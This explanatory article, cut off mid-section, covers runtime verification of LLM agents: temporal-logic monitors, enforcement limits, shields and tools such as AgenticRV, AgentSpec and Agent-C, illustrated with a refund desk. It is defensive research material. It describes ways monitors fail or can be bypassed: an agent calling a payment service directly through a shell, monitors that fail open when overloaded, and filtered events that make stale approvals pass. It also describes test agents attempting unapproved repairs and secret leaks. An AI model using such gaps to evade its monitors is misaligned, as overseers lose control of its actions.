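# Runtime verification and large language models: monitors that constrain model-driven systems, and models that help build monitors

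## What is runtime verification, and why apply it to systems run by a language model?

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science concerned with checking systems while they run. An engineer states a requirement in a formal language, and a tool translates it into a small program, called a monitor, that follows the system step by step and reports when the requirement fails. Model checking, the better-known formal technique, examines every possible execution of a system before it runs. Runtime verification examines only the current execution, so it needs far less computation and engineers can use it on systems whose internals they cannot inspect.

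Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are systems of that sort. Developers now connect them to software tools, robots and vehicles, so a model's output can move money, delete files or steer a vehicle. A monitor can check those actions. An LLM can also help with monitoring by turning an English requirement into a draft of the formal one, and it might assist the monitor while it runs. The example of a refund desk introduces the few ideas behind both uses.

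### Events, traces and labels

For example, a company might use an LLM as a customer-service agent that can look up orders, ask a human supervisor for approval and pay refunds. Company policy is that an approval must come before every refund.

An *event* is the record of one step, such as a tool call or its result, and a *trace* is the ordered sequence of events. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) defines an event as an identifier, the source that reported it, its kind, a timestamp and the accompanying data. The refund rule needs only two *atomic propositions*, or yes-or-no statements about an event: `approval` (a supervisor has just approved a refund) and `refund` (the agent asks to pay one). *Labelling* means deciding which of these are true of each event. After labelling, an order lookup is the empty set {}, a payment request is {refund}, and the trace is a sequence of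 such sets.

Labelling deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The label `approval` has to come from the supervisor's system because, as Ferrando points out, a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval. Labelling also discards information. Ferrando proves that if two traces are identical after labelling but require different verdicts, no monitor that receives only the labels can judge both correctly. With the two propositions above, for example, a monitor cannot distinguish an approval for order 17 from an approval for order 18.

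### Writing the rule in temporal logic

A *specification* is a formal statement of which traces are acceptable. Many runtime verification tools take specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for this purpose in 1977. LTL keeps the "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) of ordinary logic and adds operators that refer to positions in a trace. The last operator in this table comes from past-time LTL.

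| Operator | True at a position when |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next position |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later position |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later position |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every position from now until just before then |
| p W q (weak until) | p U q holds, or p holds forever |
| O p (once) | p holds now or held at some earlier position |

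The refund rule becomes

¬refund W approval

In words: no refund until an approval, and if no approval ever comes, no refund ever. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, lists this shape under the name "precedence". The past-time version is perhaps easier to read:

G (refund → O approval)

At every position, if there is a refund, there has been an approval. The two formulas accept the same traces. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) uses the same past-time construction for "a before b".

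Monitor builders often use past-time formulas because they take little time and memory to check. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) gave an algorithm that turns any past-time LTL formula into a checker whose running time grows linearly with the length of the trace and whose memory use stays constant. Checking the refund rule requires one stored bit, which becomes true when an event carries an approval and otherwise stays unchanged. A refund that arrives while the bit is false breaks the rule.

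### The refund monitor, step by step

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only a finite prefix of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart handle this with three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Let u be the trace so far and φ the specification. The verdict is *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ, *violated* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise. They call the resulting logic LTL3.

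One of their worked examples is a three-state monitor for the rule that a program must not start a thread before its initialisation. The automaton below is that monitor with refunds in place of threads.

- **Waiting** (undecided) is the starting state. An event with neither label leaves the monitor here. An event labelled `approval` moves it to Cleared. An event labelled `refund` but not `approval` moves it to Breached.
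- **Cleared** (satisfied) has no way out. Nothing that happens later can break the rule.
- **Breached** (violated) has no way out either. Nothing that happens later can repair the run.

Here is the automaton on one good trace and one bad one.

| Step | Good trace | State afterwards | Bad trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up order: {} | Waiting | look up order: {} | Waiting |
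| 2 | supervisor approves: {approval} | Cleared | agent requests refund: {refund} | Breached |
| 3 | agent requests refund: {refund} | Cleared | supervisor approves: {approval} | Breached |

Both traces contain the same three events, so a check that only looked for an approval somewhere in the log would pass both. The monitor tells them apart at step 2, the earliest possible point. Bauer and colleagues prove that monitors built with the LTL3 construction always give a definite verdict on the shortest trace that justifies one. Whether the money has already left the account when the monitor gives its verdict depends on where the monitor is placed in the software.

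For a formula less obvious than this one, a tool builds the automaton mechanically. It constructs two automata over infinite traces, one accepting every trace that satisfies φ and the other every trace that satisfies ¬φ. In each, it marks the states from which acceptance is still possible, then runs the finite trace through both. If the automaton for φ can no longer reach a marked state, the verdict is violated; if the automaton for ¬φ cannot, the verdict is satisfied; if both still can, the verdict is undecided. Merging the two automata and removing redundant states gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this rarely matters in practice. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the LTL formulas behind the pattern catalogue, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions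 combined.

The refund automaton does have a defect, though, and the fault lies in the formula. Cleared is permanent, so a single approval on Monday licenses every refund for the rest of the trace, to any customer. The company surely meant that each refund needs its own recent approval. Metric first-order temporal logic can express that, because it adds data (an approval of *this* order) and time bounds (within the last 24 hours):

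G ∀x (refund(x) → O≤24h approval(x))

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas of this kind for agents, such as one requiring that any destructive action on an object be approved beforehand. Robots and vehicles need signal temporal logic, which applies the same operators to continuous signals, so an atomic proposition can be a comparison such as "the distance to the nearest person exceeds half a metre".

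### A rule that the monitor cannot settle

Suppose the company adds a second policy: a confirmation must eventually follow every refund. In LTL this is

G (refund → F confirmation)

and the catalogue calls the pattern "response". It looks no harder than the first rule, yet an LTL3 monitor for it outputs "undecided" after the first event, after the thousandth, and forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the reason in two lines. Take any finite trace. Continue it with nothing but refunds, and the rule fails. Continue it with nothing but confirmations, and the rule holds. Since both futures are always open, no finite trace ever settles the matter. A refund that has gone unconfirmed for six months is still, as far as the formula goes, merely pending.

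The first policy is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many events. The second is a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property of traces combines a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues give a different, machine-checked proof. For example, if an engineer writes the refund rule with the ordinary until, ¬refund U approval, the formula also requires that an approval eventually arrives. That requirement is a liveness property, and it doesn't change the monitor. The three-state automaton is the same for both versions of the rule because they differ only on runs where neither event ever happens, and nobody observes such a run to its end.

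Monitors can be useful for some liveness properties. For example, a monitor can report that the property "an approval eventually arrives" is satisfied as soon as an approval arrives, although it can never report that the property is violated.

When a monitor can never reach a final verdict, engineers have several options, one of which is to split the undecided verdict in two. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes a monitor with four verdicts, including two provisional ones for runs that will possibly violate the property and runs that will possibly conform to it. A run with a refund still waiting for its confirmation gets the first provisional verdict, then changes to the second when the confirmation arrives. A supervisor can act on either verdict, though neither is final.

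Another way is to use finite-trace LTL, written LTLf, which evaluates formulas over completed finite traces, so an unconfirmed refund counts as a violation when the agent closes the ticket. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) adopt this reading in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, their survey of 38 studies on LLM agents, because they take an agent's plan to be a finite sequence of actions. Amjad and colleagues object to finite-trace logics for monitoring because, they argue, a monitor has only an unfinished piece of a longer behaviour, and treating it as complete gives wrong answers. The choice seems to depend on the deployment, since an agent that handles one ticket and shuts down produces a completed trace, while a service that runs for months does not. Even with LTLf, a monitor that runs while the ticket is still open has to consider what may follow. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in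 *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, therefore compute the monitor's state from the trace so far and all its possible finite continuations.

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline. "A confirmation must follow every refund within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is clear once 24 hours have passed without a confirmation. Most business rules are probably meant to have a deadline anyway.

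### Why not prove the rule in advance?

It would be better to know before deployment that the agent can never pay an unapproved refund, and model checking can sometimes prove this for conventional software. Bauer and colleagues explain that model checking checks whether all the traces a system can produce are acceptable, which requires a precise model of the system. Runtime verification checks only one trace, so it needs no such model, and the computation is far easier for most logics.

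No usable model of that kind exists for an LLM. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) explains why methods developed for smaller neural networks do not carry over. Those methods take the network's parameters as input, and LLMs commonly have more than ten billion. The same prompt can produce different outputs. Users also give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, which evidence gathered beforehand may not cover. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) adds that vendors keep updating their models, so even a successful proof about an earlier version would be out of date. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of whole pipelines containing an LLM as currently impractical, and presents runtime verification as a complement to it rather than a replacement.

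The case for monitoring is then that a monitor is easier to trust than the model. Nobody can analyse the model, but it connects to the payment system through ordinary software. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026), a companion paper on military decision support, places the monitor at the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on, because engineers can control that interface. The refund monitor has three states, so a person can check it by hand. For richer logics there are monitors such as VeriMon, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

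Runtime verification covers only the runs it observes. A trace with no violations doesn't establish how the agent will behave in later runs, so a monitor is more like a test than a proof. A monitor also doesn't determine why the model chose an action. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to request a refund and a careless supervisor approves it, the trace still satisfies the rule that refunds require approval.

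### How a monitor differs from a model acting as judge

Most people who want to check an LLM's behaviour use a classifier such as Llama Guard, a model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe categories, or prompt a second LLM to judge the first, rather than using temporal logic. Classifiers, LLM judges and formal monitors can all serve as *guardrails*, which are runtime checks that can stop or change what the system does. A formal monitor's verdict follows from the formula and the labelled trace, which determine whether it is correct, whereas a judge's verdict comes from its trained parameters, and a developer can estimate how often it is right only by testing it on examples.

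Kekatos and colleagues ran the same rules through their own reference monitor and three other engines on 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. All four flagged the same 347 attacks. Two LLM judges would be unlikely to match each other that closely, and a single judge might give different answers when run twice on the same attack. However, the matching results show only that the engines applied the rules consistently. All four used the same labels, so a mislabelled approval would have caused the same error in each.

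The two kinds of guardrail also suit different rules. Some rules concern only the current action, such as a cap on the size of a transfer, and hardly need a temporal logic. Others depend on history, for instance that the payee must come from an earlier lookup, or that a device may move at most three times in six hours. Temporal monitors suit these rules better than checks that look at one message or one call, since, as Kekatos and colleagues note, harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single call. They concede that a programmer could write custom code to track the history, but argue that a formula is easier to audit and reuse than code rewritten for each application. Other rules concern meaning, for instance that the agent must not send an abusive message or accept an implausible excuse. Kekatos and colleagues place these outside formal monitoring altogether, though a judge can at least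 attempt to check them.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because something has to label the events, and a sentence in a conversation is harder to label than a payment call. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns the messages of an LLM conversation into atomic propositions and then checks past-time LTL policies over them. If a model supplies the labels, the reasoning about order and time is still exact, but each label is only as reliable as the model. That still seems better than asking one model to do everything, since an auditor can see which label was wrong.

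### Subject, author or aide

Researchers have only recently combined runtime verification with LLMs. When Huang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they found no runtime monitors built for language models, so they took most of their examples from other neural networks, such as image classifiers. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues called runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on LLM agents, but cautioned that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

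Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* appeared between those dates and describes three roles a language model can have in relation to a monitor. It is a vision paper that proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments, so its value lies in how it divides the problem.

The model can be the *subject* of monitoring, an opaque component whose outputs the monitor supervises. The refund agent is a case of this.

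A language model can be an *author* of specifications, a role Ferrando calls "enabler." For example, a compliance officer writes that refunds need approval, the model proposes a formula for this rule, and an expert or a tool validates the formula before anyone builds a monitor from it.

A language model can also assist the running monitor, a role Ferrando calls "collaborator", by forecasting what is likely to happen next or filling gaps in what the sensors recorded. His example is a model trained on driving logs. When a pedestrian appears near a crossing, the model predicts that braking is very likely to follow, and the monitor uses this prediction to estimate the probability of a violation earlier than it could from observation alone. Ferrando considered this his most novel proposal because he knew of no predictive monitoring framework that used an LLM in this way.

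A mistake by the model has different consequences in each role. When the refund agent errs, the monitor is there to catch the error. When the model writes a wrong formula, the monitor enforces the wrong rule and raises no alarm. A casual reader would miss an error such as a formula that lets one approval cover every later refund. For the aide, Ferrando proposes a fallback. Monitor construction and enforcement stay formal, and if the model's predictions prove unreliable, the system discards them and returns to classical monitoring, so that correctness is "never compromised". That claim is too strong as stated, because somebody or something has to notice that a prediction is unreliable, and a confident false forecast can stop a vehicle that was in no danger. Filling gaps is riskier still. If the record of an approval is missing and the model supplies one, the monitor moves to Cleared because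 of an event that may never have happened.

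## When can a monitor prevent harm instead of only reporting it?

The refund monitor gives its verdict at the earliest event that justifies one, but if that event records a completed payment, the verdict comes too late to stop it. To prevent harm, the software needs a *control boundary*, a point where an action can wait until the monitor has given its verdict. The rule must also be one that the monitor can enforce by holding actions back. Security researchers began working out which rules can be enforced this way about two decades before developers connected LLMs to payment systems.

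### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor sees a single execution, so the policy has to judge each execution on its own. The monitor has no information about the future, so it cannot allow an unacceptable stage that later steps might repair, because the program might stop before the repair. The monitor also makes every rejection after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

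A halting monitor therefore cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund. Schneider makes the same point with a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

The converse is false, because halting can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Terminating the program doesn't stop the clock, so the violation happens anyway. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, halting would work, because a stopped program takes no more steps. The remedy described earlier, in which the company gives confirmations a 24-hour deadline, has the same limit. The deadline lets a monitor detect a missing confirmation, but the monitor can't produce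 one by blocking actions.

### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

A monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property that permits inaction, so a useful definition of enforcement must require more than compliance with the policy. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires both *soundness* and *transparency*. Soundness means that every sequence of actions that gets past the monitor obeys the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed the policy.

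An *edit automaton* can suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. It can therefore withhold a doubtful action while the program continues as if the action had happened, then release all the withheld actions once the sequence is acceptable. *Edit Automata* (2003) illustrates this with a market where an agent takes apples and pays for them. The automaton releases the two actions together, only after the agent has attempted both. If the agent takes apples and then does something other than pay, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the transaction.

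By this technique an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, for instance that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. (They set aside properties that even an idle program violates.)

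An automaton that holds back actions until the rule is satisfied may still be unable to enforce rules about many overlapping obligations. Suppose each refund needs its own confirmation, and the desk is so busy that a new refund always goes out before the previous one is confirmed. Every refund is eventually confirmed, but after the first refund at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding.

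Edit automata also rely on withholding an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot do this with an email if it needs the reply to decide whether the email should be sent. Nor can it insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. Another result in their 2003 report seems to matter more for language models. If the monitor must release each acceptable action before the program produces the next, and the program's actions can come in any order, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, just like monitors that only halt the program. Interactive programs usually work in this lockstep because they need an action's return value before they can continue. LLM agents mostly do too, since they read the result of one tool call before choosing another. For such agents, the extra power of edit automata probably applies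 only to actions whose results the agent doesn't need.

### Rules that no monitor can decide

Monitors are limited by *monitorability* as well as by enforcement. Theorists call a trace with the verdict "satisfied" a good prefix and one with the verdict "violated" a bad prefix. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) also describes "ugly" prefixes, after which no finite continuation leads to a good or bad prefix. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible.

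The standard example of a non-monitorable property is GF p, which requires p to hold infinitely often. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) shows that no verdict on GF p is ever possible. If p is "the agent checks in with its supervisor", then every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly because, as with the confirmation rule, the agent might check in at every later step or never again.

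The usual definition of monitorability is rather strict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) considers p ∧ GF p, which requires p to hold at the first step and infinitely often. A monitor can refute this immediately if p is false at the first step. If p is true, the prefix is ugly, meaning that no continuation can lead to a verdict. The property is therefore non-monitorable, even though a monitor for it has some use, so the paper defines *weak monitorability*, which requires only that some prefix not be ugly. Safety properties meet this weaker requirement. Amjad and colleagues prove that each has at least one bad prefix, unless every trace satisfies it.

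Some properties can be monitored but not enforced, and others can be enforced but not monitored. "An approval eventually arrives" is monitorable, but a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot make the approval arrive. A monitor can never reach a verdict on GF p ("p holds infinitely often"), but an edit automaton can enforce it when p is a check-in. The automaton holds each batch of actions until the next check-in and then releases the batch, provided that the actions can wait and that a finite run ending in a check-in counts as acceptable.

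### What the monitor has to see

These results assume that the monitor sees the relevant actions and can stop them. Ferrando's *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* explains what that requires for LLM agents in its monitoring architecture, AgenticRV. Software adapters connect AgenticRV to an agent's tools and produce events, and each monitor receives its own filtered and labelled version of those events. Some events only report an activity. Others are *decision events*, which an adapter emits before an operation, while holding it back.

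Let b(τ) be the correct answer for a trace τ, such as "permit" or "reject", and obs(τ) the sequence the monitor receives. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in the deployment. The observation is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

In words, two traces that look the same to the monitor must need the same answer. The earlier case of an approval for order 17 and a refund for order 18 shows that this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient for a correct decision rule to exist. For any sequence the monitor might receive, the decision rule can use the answer for any trace that produces that sequence, because all such traces need the same answer. This result doesn't provide an efficient monitor, and someone still has to check the condition for each rule.

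Filtering can break it in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a refund requires an approval within the last six observations. The supervisor approves, and the agent looks up six orders and then requests the refund.

| What the monitor receives | Steps from approval to refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, six lookups, refund | 7 | Reject |
| Approval, refund (lookups filtered out) | 1 | Permit |

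The monitor measures how recent an approval is by counting the events it receives, so dropping the lookups to save processing time makes an old approval look recent, even though the lookups have nothing to do with approvals. If the rule is about real time, timestamps work better than event counts.

A monitor that lacks the information to tell safe requests from unsafe ones can still prevent harm by rejecting any request that might be unsafe. It will also reject some legitimate requests, because it still can't tell the difference.

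### A guarantee with four assumptions

Let L be the set of acceptable sequences of completed effects. L is a safety property that contains the empty sequence and every beginning of each sequence in it. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and x the effect waiting at the gate. The gate must decide whether ux, which is u followed by x, belongs to L. Ferrando proves that the sequence of completed effects always stays in L under the following assumptions. The example failures come from the refund desk.

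1. Every effect passes through a control boundary. This fails if the agent can also run shell commands and uses one to call the payment service directly, where no gate is installed.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the true history. Suppose the desk may refund at most €1,000 a day and two requests for €600 arrive together. The gate compares each with a history that contains no payments and permits both, so €1,200 leaves the account.
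3. A mandatory gate rejects every x for which ux is outside L, and the operation waits for its answer. This fails if labelling drops the order numbers, so that the gate cannot match approvals to refunds. It also fails if the monitor works in the background and its verdict arrives after the payment.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does block the operation. This fails if the monitor's server times out and the software is configured to proceed without it, or if the adapter reports a block but the payment request goes out anyway.

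The proof is by induction. At the start, no effect has occurred, and L contains the empty sequence. Suppose the completed sequence u is in L and effect x is waiting. If the gate blocks x, the completed sequence is still u. If the gate releases x, the completed sequence becomes ux, which is in L because otherwise the gate would have rejected x and the adapter would have blocked it. Either way, the completed sequence remains in L.

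None of these assumptions concerns the language model, so the guarantee holds however badly the model behaves, as long as it cannot bypass the gate. But establishing the assumptions is much of the work, and the proof does not help with that. The first assumption is especially hard to uphold when an agent can write and run its own code.

### Attempts and effects

The theorem is about completed effects, but a monitor at a control boundary also observes attempts, such as a refund that is blocked before it is paid. The three-state refund monitor from the previous section doesn't distinguish attempted refunds from completed ones, and it can't leave its Breached state. Here it is beside a gate that checks only whether an approval is on record for the current request.

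| Event | Three-state monitor | Gate that checks the current request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a refund without approval | Moves to Breached; block | No approval on record; block |
| Supervisor approves | Stays in Breached | Records the approval |
| Agent requests the refund again | Still in Breached; block | Approval on record; allow |

The three-state monitor correctly reports a violation, since an unapproved request did occur. But if the software blocks requests whenever the verdict is "violated", one premature request blocks every later refund. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and notes that it does not show whether the later requests are unsafe. It can make sense for a single task that the company wants to abandon after any violation. If the refund desk should keep working after a violation, the company can use the gate to decide which requests to allow and keep the three-state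 monitor for the audit log.

Resetting the monitor after each block can erase history that still matters, though it seems like an easier repair. For example, if a supervisor has withdrawn the agent's authority to pay refunds, a reset might delete the record of that withdrawal along with the blocked attempt.

### Choosing a response, and a default

Blocking, the response that the theorem covers, leaves completed effects unchanged and lets the agent try something else. Replacement changes the action, for example by reducing a €5,000 refund to the permitted maximum. The gate then has to check the substitute too, because its decision about the original request doesn't apply to the new one. Asking a human holds the action until someone answers. That can still prevent harm, but other refunds may go out in the meantime, so the gate should check the request again before releasing it.

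Compensation comes after the effect, for example by recovering a payment from the customer's account. It gives a much weaker assurance than prevention, since the customer may have spent the money and a sent email cannot be recalled. The control boundaries that Ferrando implemented support allowing, logging, blocking and replacing. AgenticRV's general design also permits human approval and compensation, but an adapter need not offer them.

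The deployment also needs a default for when a monitor crashes, times out or returns no usable verdict. A system that *fails open* lets the action proceed, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. Failing open keeps the service running but suspends the guarantee, and an attacker who can overload the monitor may be able to choose when that happens. Failing closed is usually right for refunds, where an outage only delays customers. But it depends on doing nothing being safe, which is doubtful for an agent trying to contain a cyberattack and false for a car in moving traffic. Robots and vehicles therefore often switch to a fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers trust.

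### Dead ends, and how shields avoid them

Doing nothing can be unsafe in office software too. Suppose the refund desk has two rules:

- After opening the file of customers' card details, the agent must send no messages. (Schneider uses a similar rule, no sending after reading a file.)
- A confirmation message must follow every refund within an hour.

The agent pays an approved refund and then opens the card file. Neither step breaks a rule, so a gate that checks one action at a time permits both. But now sending the confirmation would break the first rule, and not sending it within the hour would break the second, even if the agent shuts down. Ferrando's theorem still holds because it covers completed effects, and a missing confirmation is not an effect.

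A *shield* avoids the dead end by looking ahead. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) outlines the classical construction, which models the agent and its environment as players in a game. Engineers first build a graph of the states that the two can reach and mark those that break a rule. A tool then finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the marked ones forever, whatever the environment does. While the system runs, the shield permits only actions that belong to a winning strategy, so the agent never leaves the region.

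For the refund desk, four states are enough.

| Confirmation owed? | Card file opened? | Can the agent still keep both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes, by sending the confirmation |
| No | Yes | Yes, by paying no more refunds |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The shield therefore forbids opening the file while a confirmation is outstanding and forbids refunds once the file is open. If the starting state had been outside the winning region, the engineers would have learned before deployment that the two rules were incompatible.

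The answer depends on the model of the environment. The table assumes that email always works. If the mail server can be down for an hour, the agent cannot be sure of keeping the second rule after a refund, so the shield blocks every refund. A model that leaves out real outages can let the agent reach a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule, but allowing for every conceivable outage makes the shield block so many actions that the agent is useless.

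Shields came from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes shields for circuits too complex to verify, such as a traffic-light controller that must never show green in both directions. A circuit has to produce an output at every time step, so a shield can't halt it or hold its outputs in a queue. The shield corrects a wrong output immediately and otherwise leaves the circuit alone. In one example, a wrong output leads to a state that breaks no rule, but the next input alone then determines whether a violation follows. Because the shield can change outputs but not inputs, it has to step in before the circuit reaches that state.

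Bloem and colleagues built a shield for three traffic-light rules in a fraction of a second, but their method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the rules. *Pre-shields* limit which actions a system can choose, and *post-shields* correct the action it has chosen. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that shields built from the most permissive winning strategy interfere no more than necessary. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys such enforcers for agents that learn.

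A shield suits an LLM because it needs no model of the system it protects, but it does need a model of everything the agent interacts with. For an agent that browses the web or writes to customers, it's hard to see where a trustworthy model would come from. AgenticRV doesn't build one, so its gate would let the agent open the card file.

### What AgenticRV's experiments tested

Ferrando's main experiment concerns an agent that responds to computer incidents and can gather diagnostics, save a checkpoint, apply a destructive repair and send a report outside the company. Before any repair, a temporal monitor required an approval within the previous six monitor steps and a checkpoint within the previous three. It also barred reports labelled as secret. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a marker of secret content. A script chose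 the agent's actions, with no LLM involved, and produced 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe.

With no monitor, all six unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone let two through, and the two together stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests. The temporal monitor missed a report addressed to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the script had deliberately labelled as harmless. The code-based monitor caught both but let through the repairs whose approval was missing or outdated. Ferrando designed the unsafe requests around these two monitors, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would handle requests that nobody anticipated.

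Another experiment tested the sufficiency condition. One program handled approvals and another sent reports, and each report needed approval for its own incident. With full information, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and permitted both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, an approval for one incident allowed a report on another to go out. When the temporal monitor received events only from the reporting program, it received no approvals, so the system blocked both safe reports.

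Only four runs involved an LLM, and all used a small one, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. One run completed its task safely. In the other three, the monitor blocked an unapproved repair, a repair with an outdated approval, and a report containing a secret. Ferrando presents these runs as illustrations of the mechanism rather than as evidence of how often a model misbehaves.

Speed seems unlikely to be an obstacle. A minimal workflow took 0.22 milliseconds alone and 1.33 milliseconds with AgenticRV and one monitor, a small increase compared with the time an LLM takes to answer. However, that monitor did no real work, and the measurements excluded network delays. The experiments also handled requests one at a time, so they did not test the assumption about simultaneous requests. Ferrando did not test AgenticRV with deployed remote agents or compare it with other guardrails for agents,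 such as AgentSpec.

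## How do monitors constrain agents that act through software tools, and how well?

The main test of AgenticRV used a scripted agent. Other groups have placed monitors between working language models and their tools, and tested them on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. Three of these systems differ in how developers write rules and what happens when an agent breaks one. AgentSpec attaches a short program to a type of action. Agent-C checks each tool call with a logic solver, when possible while the model is still writing the call. ContrAgent translates temporal formulas into automata. The refund desk example can illustrate all three, with a stricter policy that every refund needs an approval of the same order within the previous 24 hours.

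### Writing the refund rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a *trigger* (the event that activates it), a *check* (one or more yes-or-no conditions) and an *enforcement* (what to do if all the conditions hold). The refund policy could look like this:

```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check !approved_in_last_24h
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". `approved_in_last_24h` is a Python function that receives the user's request and the record of the agent's actions so far. A developer has to write this function, which contains all the logic about order and time. AgentSpec can therefore express almost any rule that a programmer can compute from the record, but an auditor checking whether the rule matches approvals to orders has to read the function's code.

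Commercial coding agents already contain simpler checks of this kind, such as the hooks in Claude Code and the approval policies in Codex. *ActPlane* (2026) groups AgentSpec with these and describes all of them as deterministic pattern matching on tool calls. That description fits rules about the current call, but an AgentSpec function can also search the history.

Agent-C has the order of calls built into its language. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, provide a small set of predicates such as Before, After and Forall. The refund rule becomes

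Before(refund(order = x), True, approve(order = y), x == y)

The four parts are the call to restrict, a condition for when the restriction applies (here always), the call that must come earlier, and a condition that links the two. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which has "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). If T(t) is the tool called at step t and n(t) is the order number in that call, the translation is

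∀t [ T(t) = refund → ∃s < t ( T(s) = approve ∧ n(s) = n(t) ) ]

The rule requires every refund to follow an approval of the same order. The developer can also add a condition on the earlier call's output, so that a refused request for approval doesn't count. The language has no clock, so for the 24-hour limit, the developers of the payment system would have to supply a function that Agent-C can call during the check to look up the approval's age.

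Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, which builds finite-trace LTL formulas from a fixed list of tests. Call(T) is true when the agent calls tool T, for instance, and OutHas(T, p) is true when the tool's result matches the text pattern p. For a rule that refunds must follow a policy check, they write

(¬Call(refund) U Call(check)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund)

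This writes out the weak until of the original refund rule in full, so it shares the defect that one check allows every later refund. It also accepts a check that comes back negative, because it tests only whether the call was made. A developer could fix both faults with other items on the list. OutHas can test whether the supervisor agreed, Since can measure the time since an event, and Match can compare the order number in the refund with a stored one. But the formulas cannot express a condition "for all orders", and a single stored number handles only one outstanding approval at a time.

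| Part of the policy | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval comes first | Python function | Before | Until |
| Same order | Python function | x == y | Match with a stored number |
| Within 24 hours | Python function | Function supplied by the payment system | Since |

A ContrAgent *contract* pairs such a formula, called the guarantee, with an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for instance that the policy service supplies valid data. When something fails, the report can show whether the agent or the service was at fault.

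These rules mostly concern one agent and its tools. If several agents share the refund desk, one may pass along an account number that came from a fraudulent email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can track information through any number of steps and from one agent to another. Xiao and colleagues point out, though, that a FORGE rule can require an earlier event but not a follow-up action.

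### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the supervisor has approved order 17 and the agent tries to refund order 18.

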